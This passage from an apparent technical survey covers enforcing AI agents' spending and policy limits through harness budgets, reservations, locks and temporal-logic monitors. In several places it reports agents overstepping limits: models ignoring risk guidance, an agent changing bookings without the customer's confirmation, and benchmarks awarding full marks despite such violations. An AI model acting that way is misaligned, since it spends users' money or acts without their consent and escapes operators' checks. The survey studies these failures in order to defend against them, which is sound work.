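To discourage poor answers that met the constraints, the researchers added a second model that scored how well each response answered the request, and reduced the reward for responses that did so badly. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, the original training had lowered the score from 33.5 to 21.3, and the combined reward brought it back to 31.6. But the score on unseen constraints dropped from 44.6% to 30%, not far above the model's 25.5% before any of this training.

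## Enforcing and verifying limits outside the model

No training method so far keeps an agent within its limit on every run, so a limit that must hold needs software that can refuse an action. The agent proposes a purchase or a tool call, and the harness works out what the total would be afterwards. It carries out the action only if

spent so far + cost of this action ≤ limit

This comparison doesn't depend on what the model has misread or forgotten. But it is often unclear how much of the budget an action will use until it finishes, and several agents may draw on the same budget at once. Whether the limit holds therefore depends largely on when the harness makes the comparison and which figures it uses.

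### Alerts, late stops and reservations

An alert warns that the limit is near but doesn't block anything. When a run has used about 80% of its budget, TokenOps, a cost-control system that Microsoft built for agents, switches the agent to a cheaper model and tells it to answer from what it already has. These steps alone wouldn't prevent overspending, so TokenOps also has rules that stop a run.

Other software stops a run once the cost is known. Docker's *Budget* documents a feature of the company's agent software that lets a developer cap the money, tokens or working time a run uses. The software checks the caps between turns and lets any turn that has started finish, so a run can exceed its cap by up to the amount that turn uses. In the documentation's example, a run with a cap of $0.0300 stops at $0.0312, an overshoot of 4%. If one turn could cost $5, the overshoot could be nearly $5.

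A reservation avoids this by setting aside the most that the next call could cost before the call starts. For a call to a language model, that is

input tokens × input price + maximum output tokens × output price

Suppose input costs $3 per million tokens and output costs $15. If the prompt has 4,000 tokens and the harness allows a reply of up to 2,000, it reserves $0.012 for the prompt and $0.030 for the reply, or $0.042 in total. If the reply uses only 500 tokens, the call costs $0.0195, and the harness returns the remaining $0.0225 to the budget.

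Khan compared these approaches on an agent that kept retrying a failed step, with a cap of two cents and 30 runs per system. Five existing tools exceeded the cap in every run. Three of them limit the number of steps or turns instead of money. The other two add up the cost after each call, so they allow the call that exceeds the cap. A library that reserves the worst-case cost never exceeded the cap. In tests with other models, costs under the step limits reached as much as 1,395% of the cap.

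### Two agents with $60 left

Suppose two agents share a budget with $60 left, and each wants to buy something for $50.

| Event | Balance check only | Reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A asks to buy | The harness sees $60 and agrees | The harness reserves $50, leaving $10 |
| Agent B asks to buy | The harness still sees $60 and agrees | The harness sees $10 and refuses |
| The payments go through | $100 spent, $40 over budget | $50 spent, $10 left |

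The harness has to check the balance and deduct the reservation in one indivisible step. Otherwise B's request could arrive between the check and the deduction, and the harness would again read a balance of $60. Programmers usually prevent this with a lock, which makes B's request wait until the harness has recorded A's reservation. The harness can release the lock before A's purchase is complete. If A's order fails, the harness returns the $50 to the balance and B can try again.

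Khan tested this with three agents that shared a budget of 0.06 cents and each made a call costing 0.023 cents. Without a lock, all three calls went ahead in every one of 30 trials, costing 0.069 cents in total. With a lock and a reservation of 0.031 cents per call, no trial exceeded the budget, but only one agent ran because two reservations would have exceeded it. After that agent's refund, 0.037 cents remained, so a second agent could have run if it had asked again.

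Even a correct check fails if each agent has its own copy of the balance. In an early Microsoft test of TokenOps, a research agent and a summarizing agent ran as separate programs under a $2 cap. Each kept its own count, so together they could spend $4 while every check passed. Microsoft then moved the count to a shared ledger. By default, TokenOps still reads a local copy before each call and updates the ledger afterwards, so two agents that act at nearly the same time could presumably both use an old balance. A stricter setting reads the ledger before every call, which adds a network request each time. In Docker's software, agents assigned to the same named budget draw on one shared amount.

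### Budgets that can't be spent twice

A lock protects a budget only if the programmer remembers to use it everywhere. Khan's library, token-budgets, removes this risk for programs in Rust, a language whose compiler can ensure that a program uses a value only once. Spending from a budget uses it up and returns a new one containing the remainder. Splitting a budget replaces it with two smaller ones. A program that gives the same budget to two agents therefore doesn't compile. Khan wrote the faulty three-agent program in Rust in three ways, and the compiler rejected all three.

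The program enforces the cap with ordinary arithmetic as it runs. With a single agent, a four-line Python counter that used the same cost estimates also stayed within the cap in all 30 runs. The library's advantage is preventing a particular programming mistake when several agents share a budget.

In 160 runs with varying randomness in the model's output, the library allowed no violations and wrongly refused no calls. Its default estimates are cautious, so it typically reserves four to six times the actual cost. In a trial with a five-cent cap, it let an agent do 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18. The agent spent 4.04 cents, leaving nearly a fifth of the budget unused because the next reservation didn't fit. Counting the tokens exactly beforehand makes the estimates much tighter but adds about one to two seconds to each call.

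Splitting a budget in advance can also leave it unspent. When Khan divided the 0.06 cents equally among the three agents, none could run, because each got 0.02 cents and a reservation required 0.031 cents.

Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, describes a Python library that splits budgets while the program runs. When one agent hands work to another, the library subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first agent's budget. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts. An agent with $60 that passed on an allowance of −$40 would have ended up with

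$60 − (−$40) = $100

Version 0.0.4 rejects negative amounts and fixes a fault that let runs continue after their dollar budget was spent. Sikaroudi tested a rule about customer confirmation, not the budgets, so the experiments don't show how well the budgets work in practice.

### Checks on every trade

In a trading system, code can choose the size of each trade as well as check it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, built Raven-Agent to trade on a prediction market, where a contract pays $1 if a certain event happens. A language model estimates the probability p of the event, and ordinary code compares it with the contract's price q:

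stake = ¼ × (p − q) / (1 − q) × account value

With a $1,000 account, a probability of 0.70 and a price of $0.60, the stake is $62.50. The code then applies five limits:

- the size of the trade
- the total value of open positions
- the total staked on one event
- the loss on any one position, which the system closes if the loss grows too large
- the account's fall from its highest value

The limit per event covers several small bets on the same election, which a limit per trade would miss. The last limit blocks new trades when the account has fallen too far from its peak. For example, an account that has dropped from a peak of $1,000 to $850 is down 15%.

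Wang and colleagues measured the system's returns but not how often the model proposed trades that broke a limit. They cite an earlier experiment, *Prediction Arena*, in which six models each traded with $10,000 for 57 days. Limits in the code held, including a cap of 15% of the account in any one market, but the models often ignored the guidance on risk in their prompts. This supports enforcing limits in code. However, Wang and colleagues don't report how often the models ignored the guidance or whether it contained figures, so the result doesn't show how often models break numerical limits stated in their prompts.

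### From a written rule to a formula

A single cap is easy to write code for. Company policies are harder to code because they may contain dozens of rules, some of which depend on earlier events in the run. Formal rule checking translates such rules into a logic with exact definitions, so that a program can check a run against them.

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, use linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to "and", "or" and "not". One of their example rules prohibits transactions above $10,000 without human authorization. The method could handle it like this:

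1. List the facts that matter. L means that the agent is processing a transaction above $10,000, and A means that a person has authorized it.
2. Write the rule as a formula: always (L → A), or "whenever L is true, A is true".
3. After each step of the run, a labeller marks which facts are true.
4. A monitor updates the formula and reports whether the run has broken the rule, satisfied it for good, or done neither yet.

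The labeller can be a language model, which is useful for facts such as whether an agent greeted a customer warmly. Checking a numerical limit seldom requires one, because the amount is usually in the tool call, where ordinary code can read it.

Basic temporal logic can't add numbers up. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, points out that a rule about a rate over a rolling period needs a richer logic or a special encoding. The same applies to a limit of 3,000 mg in any 24 hours. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, keep counters next to the formula. The counters track quantities such as calls to a tool or tokens used, and the formula receives only the result of each comparison, true or false:

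always (number of searches ≤ 8)
always (refund requested → amount ≤ 20)

The same checker can block an action during a run or score a recorded run later, so a developer can test an agent against the exact rule that will apply once the agent is in use.

For an in-car assistant, *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) breaks a rule into a field, a comparison sign, a threshold, a required action and a tool that reads the current state. Under one rule, when the agent sets the air conditioning, the program reads the window positions, selects every window with a value above 20, and uses a second tool to act on each one.

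### What rule checkers have achieved

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested a checker in simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Before each tool call, the checker tests whether the run could still satisfy the rules after the call. If not, the model has to generate a different call. The test uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. The table gives the share of runs without a violation when the models had the policy in their prompts but no checker.

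| Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop, ordinary customers | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| Shop, customers seeking something forbidden | 23.5% | 70.6% |
| Airline, ordinary customers | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| Airline, customers seeking something forbidden | 47.1% | 78.4% |

With the checker, every figure was 100%, because the checker blocks whatever its formulas count as a violation. This doesn't show that the formulas capture the whole policy. The more informative result is that the checker didn't make the agents less useful. Sonnet's success rate on ordinary shop tasks rose from 76.5% to 80.5%. The rules described in the paper mostly concern the order of actions, such as identifying a customer before opening an order, so the figures in the table aren't violation rates for numerical limits.

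A second language model could judge the record instead. Alamdari and colleagues compared this approach with one in which a small model only labels events and logic checks their sequence. On runs in three simulated environments, the small model with logic did as well as or better than much larger models that judged the whole record. In separate tests, the judges became less accurate as the relevant events moved further apart and as the number of rules grew. The labelling method guarantees correct verdicts only if the labels are perfect.

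The record also has to contain the facts needed to check the limit. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that the value of such checking depends as much on what the record includes as on what the rule language can express. If a log lists payments without their currency, no formula can determine whether they exceeded $500.

### Where the translation goes wrong

A formula meant to express a rule, such as a $40 limit on what each customer may receive in a quarter, can be valid and still mean something different from the rule.

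| Translation | Mistake | A case that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Each payment ≤ $40 | Caps each payment, not the total | Three payments of $15 all pass |
| Total in this conversation ≤ $40 | Ignores earlier conversations | $30 yesterday and $20 today both pass |
| Total this quarter < $40 | Rules out exactly $40 | A permitted payment that brings the total to $40 fails |
| Total this quarter in cents ≤ 40 | Uses the wrong unit | A first payment of $1 fails |

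A syntax checker would accept all four, so a high rate of valid formulas is weak evidence of good translation. In *ActPlane* (2026), a language model turned 607 written policies into rules that all compiled, and only two needed a second attempt. To check whether the rules were correct, the researchers had two AI agents review all of them and people review 100. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that language models write valid temporal formulas more than 90% of the time, but that no study has got the rate of errors in meaning below 10% on open-ended tasks.

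*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists three ways a translation can fail: it can leave out a clause, add a rule that the text doesn't support, or misstate a condition. Vague wording makes these errors more likely. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) warns that a compact rule language may also lose conditions about time. Such a loss could turn the $40 quarterly limit into a lifetime limit.

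Rules can also be too strict. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had a model translate a hospital policy into Cedar, a language for access rules. A program checked the rules for syntax errors and contradictions, and another model judged whether they matched the policy. When applied to recorded runs on ordinary tasks, the finished rules blocked 253 of the 259 in which an agent tried to change a patient's record. Mondl and colleagues treat this as a sign of thorough coverage, but they didn't measure how many of the changes were legitimate. They also warn that developers may switch off protections that interfere too often.

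Cedar doesn't keep a record of earlier requests. It can enforce a limit of $20 per payment on its own, but to enforce a limit of $40 a quarter, it needs other software to supply the running total with each request.

Automatic translation worked well in one test in the simulated shop, where Kamath and colleagues compared rules written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with their own handwritten ones. Claude's rules contained extra checks, but a small Qwen3 agent had the same compliance and success rates under both sets.

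### What a correct check can still miss

**Late costs.** Some costs become known only after the harness has decided. Khan notes that providers may charge for hidden reasoning tokens that the limit on a reply's length doesn't cover, and that a reply cancelled midway may never produce a final usage report. The token-budgets library therefore limits the spending that the provider reports, which can be less than the bill. Where prices vary, a harness can limit only the risk of overspending. Dev and colleagues did this by testing travel plans on fresh price scenarios.

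**Unmetered spending.** A harness may not record everything an agent spends. In Docker's software, using a model without price data adds nothing to the recorded cost, although the user gets a warning. An agent with web access and a card number could also buy something without using the payment tool. To enforce a spending limit, an operator has to block these ways of spending or set another limit at the bank.

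**Wrong units.** Khan's library counts money in units that it calls micro-cents and defines as $0.00001. That is a thousandth of a cent, while "micro" normally means a millionth. A developer who took the name literally would enter a $5 cap as 500 million units, which the library would treat as

500,000,000 × $0.00001 = $5,000

The library would then enforce a cap 1,000 times too high.

**Unfinished work.** A cap can stop an agent after it has bought a nonrefundable flight but before it has booked the hotel, leaving the user within budget but with a useless ticket. To prevent this, the harness could reserve the price of both before buying either. In Docker's software, a budget stop is final, and the developer has to edit the settings to raise the cap. The 80% warning in TokenOps gives an agent a chance to finish with what it has, which could avoid some of the failures that Nabi and colleagues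 saw when they enforced a tight cap.

### Testing a limit

The enforcement software and the model need different tests. A developer can test the software by sending it awkward requests, such as a negative amount, two simultaneous purchases, a cancelled call or a price in another currency. A single test with a negative amount would have revealed the fault in Concordat.

To test whether the model obeys a stated limit, the developer should run it in a simulated shop that records violations without blocking them. The most informative cases are those just below, at and just above the limit. Suppose an agent has spent $445, and the next item has one of these final prices:

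| Price | New total | Limit "at most $500" | Limit "under $500" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $54.99 | $499.99 | Buy | Buy |
| $55.00 | $500.00 | Buy | Don't buy |
| $55.01 | $500.01 | Don't buy | Don't buy |

An agent that passes these cases may still fail with another figure, unit or phrase. The tests should include limits such as $50 and $5,000, express the same amount in dollars and in cents, and vary the wording between "at most", "no more than" and "do not exceed". They should also include runs without a limit, as a control.

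The number of combinations grows quickly. Three prices, three limits, two units and three wordings make 54 combinations, or 1,080 runs at 20 runs each.

Scoring should examine every action, because the final result can hide a violation. Sikaroudi tested an airline agent that had to get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking. In one set of runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed bookings without one in 13 tasks, and the benchmark gave full marks to 8 of those tasks because the final booking was as expected. Similarly, an agent that exceeds its spending cap and then gets a refund may finish below the cap.

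### 300 runs without a violation

If the true violation rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

At a true rate of 1%, 300 clean runs in a row would happen only 4.9% of the time. A developer who sees 300 clean runs can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1%. In general, the upper bound is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

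or roughly 3 divided by n.

| Runs, all without a violation | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 160 | 1.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Khan gives a bound of 11.4% for 30 clean runs, using a slightly different formula. A bound of 1% may still be too high for some uses. An agent that does 1,000 jobs a day could break its limit nearly ten times a day and still be consistent with the test results. One violation in 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

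The calculation requires independent runs. Many of Khan's tests used a temperature of zero, so 30 nearly identical repeats may provide little more information than one. Khan therefore relies mainly on the 160 runs with varying temperatures. Repeating a few tasks causes a similar problem. Suppose a developer runs 10 tasks 30 times each, and whether the agent fails depends entirely on the task. The test has then sampled only 10 cases, and the bound is 26%.

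The test runs also have to resemble the agent's real work. Suppose the agent came close to its limit in only 6 of the 300 runs. The 1% bound then applies only to that mix of easy and hard cases. For cases near the limit, six runs without a violation can't rule out a violation rate as high as 39%. If prices rise and most purchases come close to the cap, the overall violation rate could be far above 1%, even though the original test was correct.

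A new model, a longer task, a different tool or a more insistent user can also change the rate. Sikaroudi's experiment shows the effect of a more insistent user, although its rule wasn't numerical. With cooperative customers, Claude Haiku 5.5 never broke the confirmation rule in 50 tasks, which gives an upper bound of about 6% on the violation rate. When the simulated customers responded to the first request for confirmation by telling the agent to "just do it and stop asking", the model broke the rule in 29 of 128 runs (23%) on the same set of tasks.
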